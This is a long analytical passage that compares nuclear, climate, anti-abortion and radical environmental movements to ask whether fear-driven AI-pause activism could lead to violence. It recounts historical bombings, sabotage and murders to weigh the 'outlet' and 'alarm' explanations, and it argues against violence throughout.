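On 8 December 1982, Norman Mayer, aged 66, drove a van up to the Washington Monument and threatened to blow up the monument with 1,000 pounds of dynamite unless the country held a serious debate about nuclear weapons. The Harvard Crimson's *Killing Ends 10 Hour Siege at Monument* (1982) reports that the threat trapped nine people inside for a time and emptied large government buildings nearby. Police shot him dead when he began to drive away after ten hours, and the van turned out to contain no dynamite.

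Mayer had drifted between jobs and countries all his life and had few close friends. He spoke of killing himself the year before he took up nuclear disarmament in 1978, about two years before the freeze campaign published its proposal. He told a friend that it was the first time his life had had a purpose. *Norman David Mayer*, a chronology kept by the disarmament campaign Proposition One, shows that he lost three hotel jobs between late 1981 and April 1982. He then headed north, leaving his friend a copy of *The Fate of the Earth*, a new book in which Jonathan Schell warned that nuclear war could extinguish humanity. He told the friend that giving up his life was a "small payment for saving the world". Garry Tan says the pause movement encourages the same reasoning.

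Mayer tried lawful protest for months. He stood outside the White House with large plywood signs, but the established disarmament groups took no interest in him. In November he visited the pacifist community in Baltimore that Berrigan had founded, where Berrigan's wife, Elizabeth McAlister, found him "deeply frustrated". He had already asked a fellow protester, William Thomas, to help him destroy a national monument, and Thomas had refused. In May he had tried to buy explosives in Kentucky, and the man he approached reported him to the police, who questioned him and let him go because he hadn't bought any.

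The siege came five weeks after voters in eight states had approved a freeze, so the movement's greatest success did not satisfy him. He had no part in that success, and it may have made his own failure to get a hearing harder to bear. His case supports the view that an outlet helps only people who feel it works for them. Although he read a lot of anti-nuclear writing, his case is weaker evidence that the freeze campaign created his fear, because he was afraid before the campaign began. He may have bluffed because he didn't want to hurt anyone or because he had failed to buy explosives.

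Mayer's friend Thomas could perhaps have saved him. Thomas had helped him unload the van the weekend before and knew it held no dynamite. During the siege he walked up to speak to Mayer, then went back and misled the police about whether there was an accomplice. He later said he hadn't told them there was no dynamite because he didn't want to spoil his friend's plan. When Mayer drove off, the police still believed the van might be a bomb. PauseAI's rule that members must report threatening behaviour, and Stop AI's calls about Sam Kirchner, seem better than this kind of loyalty.

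Others did try to stop Mayer. Polakoff (1982), in *Nuclear foe interred at Arlington; Star of David to mark burial place*, names Braha Marcus-Ofseyer, a peace activist who had met him a month earlier. Marcus-Ofseyer said afterwards that he "cared deeply about peace" but that his methods were not rational. Charles Greenspan, a survivor of Nazi concentration camps who had once hired Mayer, flew from Miami to talk to him and learned on the plane that he was dead.

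The organised movement distanced itself from Mayer. In the anarchist newspaper Fifth Estate, *Norman Mayer and the Missile X* (1983) attacked an arms-control spokesman for dismissing him as a "fringe" type. Proposition One's *Handling of Siege Pleases Police*, an activists' leaflet, complained that some people in the freeze movement had slandered him. On *CBS Evening News with Dan Rather*, Moyers (1982) wondered whether Mayer had become a criminal because nobody would listen. The affair did the campaign little visible harm, since the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the following May, though the result might have been different if Mayer had killed someone.

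### Violence against nuclear power in Western Europe

The European movements against nuclear technology were also mostly peaceful, but GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, notes a few exceptions at the fringe, including murder.

In July 1977 about 60,000 people marched against Superphénix, a fast breeder reactor under construction at Creys-Malville in eastern France. According to Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Memento Malville*, 5,000 gendarmes met them with 2,500 grenades. The demonstrator Vital Michalon died, two others were maimed, and about a hundred were hurt.

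In January 1982 somebody fired five rockets at the unfinished reactor. Multinational Monitor's *French Nuclear Reactor Hit by Protest Missiles* (1982) reports that they injured nobody but left a hole 14 inches deep in the concrete, and that an anonymous caller said the attacker was a "pacifist-ecologist" who had taken precautions. In 2003 Chaïm Nissim, who had since sat in Geneva's parliament for the Green Party, admitted firing the rockets with a weapon supplied through terrorist groups. He still called the attack non-violent because he had tried to make sure that no worker would be hit. The plant's manager said that 20 people had been working on the site and that one rocket landed 20 metres from one of them. An attacker's good intentions are a poor guarantee of anyone's safety. The attack also failed to stop the reactor, which opened a few years later. Global Chance's *Nuclear Power* records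 other attacks on the French electricity industry in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly on pylons.

Armed groups that already existed carried out the killings. ETA, which fought for Basque independence, took up the campaign against a nuclear plant at Lemóniz in northern Spain. A bomb there killed two people (Auñamendi Eusko Entziklopedia, *Lemoniz Nuclear Power Plant*), and ETA later murdered two of the plant's officials. In West Germany, an unknown attacker shot dead Heinz-Herbert Karry, a state economics minister, in 1981. The Revolutionary Cells, a left-wing terrorist group, claimed the killing and gave his support for nuclear power as one of their reasons, but said they had meant only to wound him.

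Neither the outlet argument nor the alarm argument applies well to this route to violence, in which an existing terrorist group adopts a popular cause. ETA didn't need a frightened public to become violent, but it could hope to win support by attacking something that many Basques opposed. The anarchist cells that already attack data centres could use fear of AI in the same way.

Spain never opened the Lemóniz nuclear plant, so a militant could claim that murder had worked, although the plant had also faced years of mass protest. That claim would be harder to make about AI, because one building site is far easier to stop than a technology that companies in several countries are developing.

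Americans who feared nuclear weapons could vote for a freeze, while the French government made little effort to satisfy its critics. This difference fits the earlier evidence that real influence over policy reduces violence. But Western Europe also had more established terrorist groups with weapons to share, and comparing so few countries can't separate the two explanations.

### The climate groups

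Extinction Rebellion began in Britain in 2018 and Just Stop Oil in 2022. Germany's Last Generation grew out of a hunger strike in Berlin in 2021. All three used civil disobedience. They blocked roads, threw soup or paint at famous objects, and usually waited for the police. Last Generation's members also promised to act under their own names, which makes it hard for any of them to prepare for violence in secret.

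Extinction Rebellion's principles call non-violence "the most effective way to bring about change". This is the kind of strategic reason that Tan distrusts when Eliezer Yudkowsky gives it. In the eight years since, the group has damaged property, for instance by breaking windows at a bank's headquarters, but is not known to have attacked people. A strategic commitment can evidently last for years, at least while members still believe in the strategy.

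Their language was often as bleak as that of the AI campaigners. Roger Hallam, who co-founded both British groups, told the BBC in 2019 that climate change would kill six billion people this century, far more than most climate scientists predict. Last Generation chose its name because its members thought they were the last people who could prevent irreversible climate change, and they call the government's inaction suicidal. Many young people were already anxious about the climate, so the groups had a frightened audience.

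Much of the violence at these movements' protests came from people other than the protesters. Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *A Climate of Repression* discusses the growing number of attacks on German activists by members of the public, and shows a taxi driving into an activist in Berlin in February 2023.

### Tadzio Müller and the "green RAF"

In November 2021 Tadzio Müller, who co-founded the German anti-coal group Ende Gelände, told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that anyone who prevented climate protection would create a "green RAF". The Red Army Faction (RAF) was a West German terrorist group that killed more than 30 people. Müller expected activists to smash car showrooms and sabotage gas plants or pipelines as early as the following summer, and thought a few might go underground.

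The Nation's *Don't Sabotage the Climate Movement by Turning to Violence* quotes his reasoning. He said protest works like a fire alarm in that it changes public opinion, and "then politicians must act accordingly. But they don't act." This reasoning fits the outlet argument, since it predicts violence when the outlet is blocked.

The following years were a fairly hard test of this prediction. In May 2023 German police raided Last Generation's members on suspicion of forming a criminal organisation, an offence that TIME reports could bring up to five years in prison. About 80 percent of Germans in one survey thought the group's protests were wrong. A British judge sentenced Hallam to five years in 2024 for helping to plan a motorway blockade, and an appeal court later reduced this to four. Last Generation gave up road blockades in early 2024 and later changed its name. Just Stop Oil held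 its last protest in April 2025. Extinction Rebellion continues, and in November 2026 took its protests about AI to Downing Street.

As far as anyone knows, no green RAF has emerged from these groups. Sabotage has increased, as Müller expected. Last Generation's members shut valves on oil pipelines in 2022, and that December about 200 activists damaged a cement works in southern France. The attack on Berlin's power cables in January 2026 fits his prediction best, because those who claimed it named the fossil fuel industry as a target. But the Vulkangruppe behind it has been active since 2011, so the failure of recent climate protest can't explain why the group exists.

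After the power cut, a journalist asked a German climate activist whether such sabotage showed that the movement had become more radical. In *Has the climate movement become radicalised?* the activist answers that it shows the exact opposite. The activist also thinks the movement should become more radical, so the answer isn't an attempt to make the movement look moderate.

Politicians used the comparison too. In 2022 the German conservative Alexander Dobrindt warned of a "climate RAF". Lederer and his co-authors (2024) suggest that talk of "eco-terrorism" may itself be a verbal escalation by critics of the protests. According to The Listener, Germany's domestic intelligence service declined to monitor Last Generation and called the group "highly democratic".

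Müller has since told The Berliner that a smaller and more militant movement will form at the edges of existing organisations. He gave no date, so this prediction is harder to disprove than his first one. It may also be too early to judge, because the RAF formed about two years after the student protests peaked in 1968, and Just Stop Oil ended its campaign in 2025. So far, the record looks more like the simulation of repeated failure, in which most disappointed protesters stop protesting.

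### Property, self-harm and people

| Movement | Damage to property | Self-harm | Attacks on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, United States | Pacifists hammered on missile parts | Hunger strikes | Mayer's threat was a bluff |
| Nuclear power, Western Europe | Rockets, bombs and attacks on pylons | A German teacher's suicide in 1977 | Murders by ETA, and a killing claimed by the Revolutionary Cells |
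| Climate change | Sabotage of pipelines, a cement works and power cables | Hunger strikes and at least two suicides in the United States | None known by the three groups |

Property damage and attacks on people don't necessarily rise together. Climate protesters have damaged a good deal of property without going on to attack people, so vandalism is weak evidence that murder will follow. But some sabotage does endanger people. A power cut in midwinter, for example, is dangerous for anyone who depends on electric heating or medical equipment.

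People arguing about PauseAI rarely discuss self-harm. A frightening message could lead a desperate person to hurt himself without making him a danger to others, and critics who count only attacks would miss that. Organisers who welcome hunger strikers have particular reason to consider this risk.

### What the small number of attacks can show

Gallup's figure of 52 percent represents nearly 90 million American adults. Suppose only one million of them were very frightened, about as many as came to the New York rally. If each had a 1 in 50,000 chance of attacking somebody in a year, as in the invented example used earlier, there would have been 20 attacks a year. Nobody seems to have recorded anything close to that.

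If no attacks happen among n people watched for a year each, the true yearly rate is probably below 3/n, because at a higher rate there would be less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no attacks. One million people over the four years from 1981 to 1984 gives n = 4 million and a limit of about 1 in 1.3 million a year. There is no complete list of attacks from those years, so the count of zero may be too low. Even three attacks would raise the limit only to about 1 in 500,000 a year.

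This counts heavily against Tan's strong version of the alarm argument. It counts less against Nirit Weiss-Blatt's version, which requires only that there be a few people like Mayer, though he hurt nobody.

By the same arithmetic, the attack on Sam Altman's home is weak evidence about how dangerous fear of AI is. If 100,000 people have been very frightened of AI since PauseAI began three and a half years ago, and they commit attacks at the highest rate the first of those limits allows, the chance of at least one attack is about 23 percent. One attack is therefore compatible with AI fear being no more dangerous than nuclear fear was, although it would be more surprising if the nuclear rate was far below the limit.

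None of this proves that the freeze campaign prevented attacks, because there might have been just as few in America without it. Most people are very reluctant to hurt anyone, and those who blamed Reagan or the Soviet leadership would have had to get past armed guards. Opponents of abortion did bomb American clinics in the same years, but clinics were nearby and poorly protected, and the bombers believed that killing was already going on inside them.

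TIME's survey found widespread fear months before the New York rally, when the freeze was still mainly a local campaign. Most of that fear probably came from the arms race and from what the two governments were saying, so g in the earlier model was close to 1, as PauseAI says it is for AI.

### How fear of AI differs

| | Nuclear weapons, early 1980s | Climate change, since 2018 | Advanced AI, since 2023 |
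|---|---|---|---|
| When the worst might come | Any day, or never | Over decades, by degrees | Within a few years, according to some campaigners |
| Who seems responsible | Two governments and their armed forces | Thousands of companies, and most consumers | A few companies with well-known chief executives |
| Largest protests | Nearly a million people in New York | Millions worldwide in September 2019 | About 1,000 people |
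| Visible progress | Referendum wins, then arms treaties | Climate laws and cheaper clean energy | Public attention, but no pause |

The most worrying difference is probably that people can blame the danger of AI on named executives. Someone who feared nuclear war in 1982 could hardly imagine that killing one engineer would prevent it, whereas a frightened person today can see Altman, who lives on an ordinary city street, as the source of the whole danger. Climate activists have seldom threatened oil executives, but most climate protests took place before the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024, which gave later attackers an example to copy.

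Many Americans once expected nuclear war within five or ten years, so short timelines are less specific to AI than they seem. But those Americans thought of war as something that might happen, and each year without one could reassure them. A year without catastrophe doesn't reassure people who think AI will kill everyone by a certain date. They may see every new model as a step closer and feel that the time for petitions is running out.

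The internet has also made it easier to take in a movement's warning without meeting anyone. Mayer had to drive to Baltimore to look for radicals, and the people he met there could see how frustrated he was. Daniel Moreno-Gama could read PauseAI's server from a suburb of Houston.

The nuclear freeze campaign reached frightened people through churches, unions and town meetings they already took part in. If it restrained some of them, its ties to those institutions may have mattered more than its rallies, and PauseAI has few such ties.

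## Movements that produced violent splinter groups

The campaigns against nuclear weapons and climate change led to very few attacks on people. Other mass movements had offshoots that burned, bombed or killed. Three of these movements are well documented: the Italian protests of the late 1960s, American opposition to abortion, and radical environmentalism. The timing of their violence helps test the outlet and alarm arguments. If protest works as an outlet, violence should come when the outlet fails or closes. If a movement's language is to blame, violence could come at any time, and attackers should justify it with the movement's own claims.

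### Italy's protest wave

Between 1966 and 1973, one group after another in Italian society began to protest. Students occupied universities, and in the "hot autumn" of 1969 huge numbers of factory workers went on strike for better pay and more say at work. Shopkeepers protested against supermarkets, and prisoners against their living conditions. Sociologists call such a period a protest cycle, because protest spreads from group to group, peaks and dies down.

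The Red Brigades, who became Italy's best-known left-wing terrorists, formed in 1970. At first they burned factory managers' cars, and in 1972 they briefly kidnapped a manager. They committed their first planned murder in 1976, and in 1978 they kidnapped and killed Aldo Moro, a former prime minister. The worst violence therefore came years after the largest strikes and marches.

Della Porta and Tarrow (1986) argue in *Unwanted Children* that political violence was a product of the protest cycle, though most protesters never wanted it. In their account, violence was present from the start but changed in form. Early on, most of it broke out in crowds, when demonstrators fought the police or political opponents. As mobilisation declined, small groups carried out more of it in planned attacks. By then many moderates had won concessions, joined a union or party, or gone home. The remaining militants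 had fewer people to restrain them and were competing for a shrinking number of recruits.

Part of this pattern can arise from arithmetic alone. Suppose there are 1,000 protests in the peak year, 50 of them violent, and 300 protests three years later, 45 of them violent. The violent share has tripled from 5 to 15 percent, although the number of violent protests has fallen slightly. For people worried about attacks, the number matters rather than the share. In Italy, violence did eventually rise in absolute terms, since left-wing groups killed far more people in the late 1970s than before 1973.

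People took up arms partly out of disappointment and partly because some of them thought they were defending themselves. In December 1969, close to the peak of the strikes, neo-fascists bombed a bank in Milan and killed 17 people. The police first blamed anarchists, and many on the left concluded that parts of the state were protecting the real bombers. Neither the outlet argument nor the alarm argument does much to explain violence that begins with a movement's enemies.

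A second wave of protest in 1977 shows more clearly what can happen when politics seems closed. In Bologna, which the Communist Party governed, a member of the security forces shot a student dead, and armoured vehicles then patrolled the streets. The party was also helping to keep the national government in office, and many young protesters came to see it as a defender of the police, which left them without a large party to speak for them. More people came to favour political violence, and by the end of the year terrorism was overshadowing the protest movements. Because these protesters were numerous and angry, their movement is better described as blocked than as shrinking.

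### Sixteen groups that went underground

*Disappearing Social Movements* (Zwerman, Steinhoff and della Porta, 2000) studied 16 clandestine groups that came out of the left-wing protests of the same era in Italy, Germany, Japan and the United States. It found that activists in all four countries went underground for similar reasons: the authorities became more repressive when protest peaked, the activists were committed to particular ideologies, and they had personal ties to others making the same choice.

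This puts the turning point at the peak of the cycle, earlier than *Unwanted Children*, which places it during the decline. Both accounts could be right if activists go underground at the peak but commit their worst violence later, when the mass movement has shrunk. The Red Brigades fit this sequence. They formed a year after the hot autumn and committed their first planned murder six years later. Zwerman and her co-authors also found that activists' conflicts over their underground identities affected the kind of violence they committed.

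The finding about personal ties complicates PauseAI's argument that companionship restrains people, because friendship drew people into violence in these groups. Companionship seems to restrain people only when their companions oppose violence, as those in PauseAI do.

Later work supports the finding about repression. In *On Violence and Repression*, Della Porta (2014) concludes that repression often escalates violence instead of controlling it. AI protesters have faced nothing comparable so far; police have arrested them for blocking doors, but nobody has shot at them.

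### Operation Rescue and the clinic murders

American opponents of abortion began attacking clinics soon after *Roe v. Wade* legalized abortion nationwide in 1973. *The Utility of Deterrence-Based Sanctions in the Prevention of Violence* (Bartholomew, 2012) dates the first documented attack, an arson in Oregon, to 1975. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, violence increased every year from 1977 until 1985, when there were 148 incidents. Isolated individuals and small fringe groups committed the violence, and many people in the movement condemned them.

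The worst period of bombing came when the lawful movement was drawing record crowds and had the support of a newly re-elected president. *Wrath of Angels* (Risen and Thomas, 1998) describes a march of 70,000 people in Washington in January 1985, which President Reagan addressed by telephone. Four weeks earlier, on Christmas Day, bombers had struck three abortion facilities in Pensacola, Florida. Despite his support, Reagan had not ended abortion, and the marchers were losing hope that he would. Dallas Blanchard and Terry Prewitt, whose interviews with clinic bombers Bartholomew summarises, think his first election raised expectations so high that some activists gave up on conventional protest when little changed. The psychologists who study failed protest suspect that the effect of failure depends on what people expected, and this account fits that view.

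In 1987 Randall Terry, a used-car salesman from New York State, co-founded Operation Rescue to organise mass civil disobedience. Its members sat down in front of abortion clinics to close them, much as Stop AI later did at OpenAI. At the first big blockade, in New Jersey that November, 350 people from 19 states shut a clinic for a day, and police arrested 200 of them. A year later, Terry predicted more than 500,000 arrests over the following year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *500,000 Arrests Seen in Clinic Protests in ’89*. There had been about 9,000 in the previous six months.

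Operation Rescue's campaign of clinic blockades soon shrank. Supporters of abortion rights sued repeatedly and bankrupted regional chapters, judges imposed heavier penalties, and police became rougher. On Mother's Day 1989, more than 1,500 people rallied in Chicago and police arrested nearly 200. A similar event the next year drew 100 people and led to 26 arrests, according to the Marxists Internet Archive's *Is Operation Rescue Over?*, an article by opponents of the blockades.

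The murders began in March 1993, when Michael Griffin shot the doctor David Gunn in Pensacola. In August, Shelley Shannon shot and wounded another doctor, George Tiller, in Kansas. Paul Hill murdered the doctor John Britton and his escort James Barrett in Pensacola in July 1994, and John Salvi murdered two clinic receptionists near Boston that December.

No single source gives comparable figures for the whole period, but these are enough to show the order of events. The 1994 and 1995 counts of arson and bomb threats come from the National Abortion Federation, an association of abortion providers, and appear in *Wrath of Angels*.

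| Period | Protest | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Large lawful marches | 18 bombings and 6 arsons |
| 1985 | 70,000 people march in Washington | 148 incidents of all kinds, the peak of the 1980s |
| 1988 | 188 blockades and more than 11,000 arrests | Lower |
| 1989 | 201 blockades, the highest number | Lower |
| 1993 | Fewer blockades, and lawsuits against the organisers | Rising; one murder |
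| 1994 | Blockades become a federal crime in May | Four murders, 5 arsons and 14 bomb threats |
| 1995 | Very few blockades | 10 arsons and 28 bomb threats |

The killings were also clustered. The National Abortion Federation (2022) counted 11 murders between 1977 and 2021, five of them within 22 months, or about 4 percent of that period.

### A murder that split the movement

Opponents of abortion divided most sharply after the murder of David Gunn, an abortion doctor, because they disagreed about whether it was justified. This differs from the usual picture of a splinter group, in which the militants leave before they turn to violence.

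Hill formed a group called Defensive Action to argue that lethal force was justified, and wrote a statement defending it. Christianity Today's *Florida Shootings Stifle Pro-lifers* (1994) reports that around two dozen pastors and leaders of rescue organisations signed the statement, none of them from the mainstream movement. Most anti-abortion groups condemned the killings.

In April 1994 about 80 activists met in Chicago and tried to settle the dispute. Joseph Scheidler, a veteran militant who had worked with many of them, was shocked by how far support for violence had spread. Operation Rescue's new leader would not compromise, and over the next few months his opponents founded the American Coalition of Life Activists. Half of its regional directors had signed Hill's statement. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremists, many of its members had been prominent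 in Operation Rescue.

Hill's attack then destroyed what was left of the mass movement. Risen and Thomas write that the public stopped listening to leaders who condemned the violence and lost all tolerance for blockades. A large peaceful campaign could do little to protect its reputation once a few people on its fringe had killed. PauseAI has the same reason to fear an attacker, whether or not he was ever a member.

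### Lost protest or long preparation?

One explanation for the murders is that suppressing non-violent protest led to anti-abortion violence. Rienzi (2000) makes this argument in *Safety Valve Closed* and adds that lawmakers ignored a widely accepted principle when they suppressed the protest. A 1997 Publishers Weekly review of Risen and Thomas's *Wrath of Angels* describes activists who found lobbying too slow and took up increasingly radical tactics.

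The dates partly support Rienzi. *Antiabortion violence* (1993), an article in a women's health journal, reports that violence dropped in 1988–1990, when the blockades were at their height, and rose again in 1992–1993, after the blockades had faded. But the total number of incidents had peaked in 1985, more than two years before Operation Rescue's first big action, so the blockades can't have started the decline.

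The federal law against clinic blockades also came too late to explain the first murder. President Clinton signed the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act (FACE) in May 1994, 14 months after Gunn's death. It allowed up to six months in jail and a $10,000 fine for a first non-violent blockade. Before 1993, blockaders usually got a small fine or a few days in jail, partly because many police officers and prosecutors sympathised with them, according to Type Investigations' *How the Crackdown on the Rioters Who Stormed the U.S. Capitol* (2021). Lawsuits had already restricted much of this civil disobedience before FACE, so Rienzi's argument can still hold, but only if it is about civil disobedience in general rather than FACE.

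Hill's own case is harder to reconcile with it. He protested outside the Pensacola clinic regularly in the weeks before he killed. In June 1994 the staff wanted him charged under FACE for screaming at patients, but an FBI agent refused to arrest him. Local police arrested him for disorderly conduct a week later and released him. On the morning of the murders he was back with pamphlets and wooden crosses, and he protested until minutes before the attack. Perhaps lawful protest seemed useless to him, as it did to Norman Mayer at the Washington Monument. If so, the problem was that belief rather than a law that stopped him from protesting.

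The rival explanation is that years of calling abortion murder prepared people to kill. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *The End Does Not Justify the Fanatical Means of Terrorism* pointed out that radical groups, including Operation Rescue, had declared Gunn "wanted" before Griffin shot him. The killers did use the movement's language. Hill told Christianity Today that the commandment against murder required people to prevent murder, by force if necessary. Two weeks before his attack, he wrote to supporters about "blood guilt". The same biblical idea had moved Terry to found Operation Rescue, but Terry had concluded from it that Christians should sit in front of clinic doors.

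Thousands of people acted on the same premise by joining a sit-in, and a very few by committing murder. Nirit Weiss-Blatt says something similar about warnings of extinction. The precedent is more troubling for Stop AI, which talks of "attempted murder", than for PauseAI.

But the message alone can't explain the sudden change. Opponents had called abortion murder since at least 1973, and millions of Americans agreed, yet nobody murdered an abortion doctor for 20 years. The new elements in 1993 were an example to follow and an open argument that following it was right. Shannon attacked five months after Griffin, and Hill had publicly defended both. Hill later told Risen and Thomas that he had been wondering who might act next, and then asked himself what would happen if he did.

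The most convincing account combines the two explanations. The accusation of murder had always been available as a justification for violence. When the blockades collapsed, the committed activists lost both the tactic they believed in and the company of thousands of more moderate people. The remaining militants then saw a different tactic in one killing and the praise for it. If this is right, the most dangerous moment for a movement is just after an attack, when other activists begin to defend the attacker.

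Later events suggest that violence does not come only from defeat. In 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the anti-abortion movement's greatest victory. Arsons, burglaries and death threats against providers rose immediately, according to the National Abortion Federation's *NAF 2024 Violence & Disruption Report*, and the federation believes the victory emboldened extremists. The federation campaigns for abortion rights and relies partly on reports from its own members, but its account resembles the German finding that well-attended far-right marches encourage people who are already inclined to attack.

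Opponents of abortion also had a reason to think violence worked. Hill pointed out to the police who arrested him that a closed clinic performs no abortions that day. *Aftershocks* (Jacobson and Royer, 2011) counted more than 300 serious attacks between 1973 and 2003 and, according to Bartholomew, found that such violence reduced both the number of providers and the abortion rate. Eliezer Yudkowsky's practical case against violence over AI would therefore have been weaker for Hill's audience.

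### Did laws against blockades provoke attacks?

William Pridemore and Joshua Freilich published the first test of whether laws that protect abortion clinics deter attacks or provoke a backlash in 2007. They used a survey of 361 clinics in 48 states to compare clinics' experiences in 2000 in states with and without these laws. They allowed for differences in abortion rates, religious conservatism, women's incomes and violence against women. The laws had no visible effect in either direction.

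That result is less informative than it sounds. UPI reports that only 7 percent of the clinics, or about 25, had suffered major violence or vandalism. Suppose half the clinics were in states with protective laws, and nine of those had suffered a major attack, compared with 16 of the others. Chance could easily produce a gap that large, so even a law that prevented nearly half of all major attacks might have appeared to have no effect. The survey also couldn't test FACE, because by 2000 it applied in every state.

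Bartholomew instead compared each state before and after it passed a law, using a dataset he assembled of 1,324 incidents from 1975 to 2008.

| Change in expected incidents | Violence and serious property crime | Harassment and vandalism |
|---|---|---|
| After a state law | +82% | +77% |
| After FACE | +18% (chance could explain it) | +104% |

He concludes that the laws provoked a backlash. But his results for serious attacks changed when he divided the state laws by what they prohibited. The link between those laws and serious attacks was no longer statistically significant, while the increase after FACE grew to 47 percent and became significant.

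A deeper problem with the finding about FACE is that the Act took effect everywhere at once, and Bartholomew's model has no separate way to allow for nationwide changes. Its estimate of FACE's effect therefore includes almost anything else that differed between the years before and after 1994, such as record-keeping. Planned Parenthood, which runs many of the clinics, supplied 869 of the 1,990 reports he had before removing duplicates, and it had started collecting them only in 1991. Harassment in the 1980s was much less likely to enter his data.

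Legislators tended to pass the state laws when attacks were increasing, so more attacks after a law might be a continuation of the trend that led to it. Bartholomew's own yearly counts also show that violent attacks peaked in the mid-1990s, around when most of the laws were already in force, which doesn't fit a lasting backlash. The laws clearly ended the blockades, but the evidence is too weak to show whether they provoked or prevented violence.

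A repeal of FACE would allow another comparison. In 2025 the Republican majority on a House committee voted to advance a repeal bill, according to Ms. Magazine's *Murder, Pardons and Impunity*. If the safety-valve theory is right, serious attacks should become less common once mass blockades return. But so much else has changed since 2022 that researchers would again struggle to isolate the cause.

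### Earth First! and the Earth Liberation Front

Of the people in these movements, radical environmentalists most resemble those who fear extinction from AI. They believed that industrial society was destroying life on Earth, and many expected that society to collapse. They damaged a great deal of property but killed very few people, if any.

Dave Foreman, a former wilderness lobbyist, and several friends founded Earth First! in the United States in 1980 after losing patience with compromise. Its activists blocked logging roads and sat in trees, and some secretly sabotaged logging equipment. Foreman openly promoted sabotage on the condition that nobody got hurt, which was difficult to guarantee. In 1987 a saw at a California mill hit a metal spike in a log and badly injured a worker. Nobody has shown that an Earth First! activist put the spike there, but the group was known for defending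 tree spiking.

The movement split over such tactics and over its politics. In 1990 Judi Bari and other organisers in northern California, who wanted loggers as allies, publicly gave up tree spiking. Foreman left the same year, complaining that Earth First! had become too left-wing. That May a bomb exploded in Bari's car and almost killed her. Police arrested her as a suspect, but prosecutors never charged her, and a jury later found that officers had violated her rights. The bombing and arrest could have given her followers an excuse to retaliate, but they went ahead with a summer of non-violent protest.

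Activists in Britain founded the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) in 1992 because they wanted to continue sabotage while Earth First! there was turning to open protest. The ELF worked in small anonymous cells, and from 1996 American cells set fire to buildings, including a Colorado ski resort in 1998, where they caused about $12 million of damage. Their guidelines required them to take every precaution against harming people or animals, and their fires are not known to have killed anyone. Stop AI's founders split from PauseAI over sit-ins rather than sabotage.

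The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) split from Earth First! in Britain while Earth First! was new and growing, so it is not a case of violence in a dying movement. The saboteurs left because the majority was becoming more moderate. A movement's success in drawing ordinary people can therefore also lead its militants to leave.

### Why the fear of collapse rarely led to killing

Bron Taylor, a scholar of religion and environmentalism, examined 18 years of this history in a 1998 article. He found much revolutionary and warlike language but no sign that activists had tried to kill or seriously injure people. He argued that other features of the movement counteracted its apocalyptic beliefs. Activists regarded all life as sacred, which made it hard to exclude the lives of loggers and executives. They had no authoritarian leader who could order violence, and they debated tactics in their own publications.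 Most also kept ties to relatives, jobs and other campaigners, unlike members of the isolated sects that have committed murder.

Taylor's argument has passed a reasonable test, because the ELF's most destructive years came after he finished his research. In 2002 the FBI told Congress that the ELF and a related animal-rights network had committed more than 600 crimes since 1996. If arson naturally led to murder, there were many opportunities for that to happen in several hundred more crimes. Luck may also have helped prevent deaths, since people who set fire to buildings at night can't be certain that they are empty.

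His reasons apply more strongly to the pause movement's members than to people who only read its warnings. PauseAI's members argue openly and mostly live ordinary lives. Because they want to save humanity, they have at least as much reason to value human life as the environmentalists had.

Apocalyptic beliefs about AI are also more worrying than those of some radical environmentalists, who thought that industrial society would collapse by itself and that wild nature would then recover. Those environmentalists could wait for the collapse, and sabotage was a way to save a particular forest in the meantime. People who expect AI to kill everyone foresee no such recovery, so they may feel much greater pressure to prevent the catastrophe.

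### What Kaczynski took from the movement

Some of Earth First!'s opponents blamed it for Theodore Kaczynski's bombings, which killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. The group cannot have inspired him to start, because he sent his first bomb two years before it existed. The manifesto he published in 1995 also draws more on academic books, especially those of the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, than on environmentalist writing.

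There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a movement's journal helped Kaczynski choose a target. In 1994 he murdered Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive whose former firm he blamed for improving Exxon's image after a disastrous oil spill. Prosecutors later quoted a letter in which he said an article in the Earth First! journal had drawn his attention to the firm. Critics also alleged that he had attended an environmentalists' meeting in Montana that year, but nobody has proved it.

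If Kaczynski told the truth in the letter, the movement's journal influenced only his choice of Mosser as a victim. It may not have changed the number of attacks, because he had been choosing victims for 16 years and would probably have chosen someone else. An AI campaigner who publishes an angry article about a named executive could similarly influence whom an already dangerous person attacks.

### What the three histories share

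| Violence | Who committed it | The mass movement at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Italian street fighting, late 1960s | Crowds | Growing |
| Planned attacks by Italian groups, 1970s | Clandestine groups of former protesters | Shrinking after 1969, then blocked in 1977 |
| American clinic bombings, early 1980s | Isolated people and small groups | Growing but disappointed |
| American clinic murders, 1993–94 | Individuals at the militant edge | Shrinking and under legal attack |
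| ELF arson, from 1996 | Anonymous cells | Divided, with open protest continuing |

Both growing and shrinking movements produced violence. Decline seems to affect how deadly the violence becomes more than whether it occurs, since the planned murders in both Italy and the United States came after mass protest had declined. But this evidence comes from only two countries, and the ELF killed no one even though its parent movement was declining.

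Impatience appears in these cases more consistently than decline does. The Red Brigades thought the Communists had given up on revolution, anti-abortion militants thought lobbying was too slow, and Foreman had tired of compromise. Sam Kirchner's reported complaint about Stop AI was similar. But impatience is extremely common among campaigners, and nearly all who feel it stay peaceful.

In these movements, unusually, some activists had publicly argued for the tactic before others used it widely. Revolutionary groups in Italy debated armed struggle, Hill collected signatures in support of lethal force, and Foreman promoted sabotage. What these arguments permitted also seems to have mattered. Hill defended killing and then killed, whereas Foreman ruled out harming people, and later saboteurs mostly followed that rule. No pause group argues for violence. Guido Reichstadter's post about shooting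 developers comes closest, which made it more dangerous than another frightening banner would have been.

### The danger of choosing violent movements

People study these movements because they produced violence, so their histories have the same weakness as the biographies of lone attackers. Movements that never hurt anyone also have angry pamphlets, quarrels over tactics and disappointed members.

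Almost every mass movement shrinks eventually, so finding that several violent movements were in decline wouldn't by itself show that decline leads to violence. Suppose that 90 percent of movements are in decline within a few years of their peak, and that decline has nothing to do with violence. There would still be a 73 percent chance that any three violent movements were all in decline by then (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). To learn whether decline matters, researchers would have to compare the number of violent offshoots among movements that declined and movements that didn't. The nuclear freeze campaign would count as a movement that declined without producing a violent offshoot.

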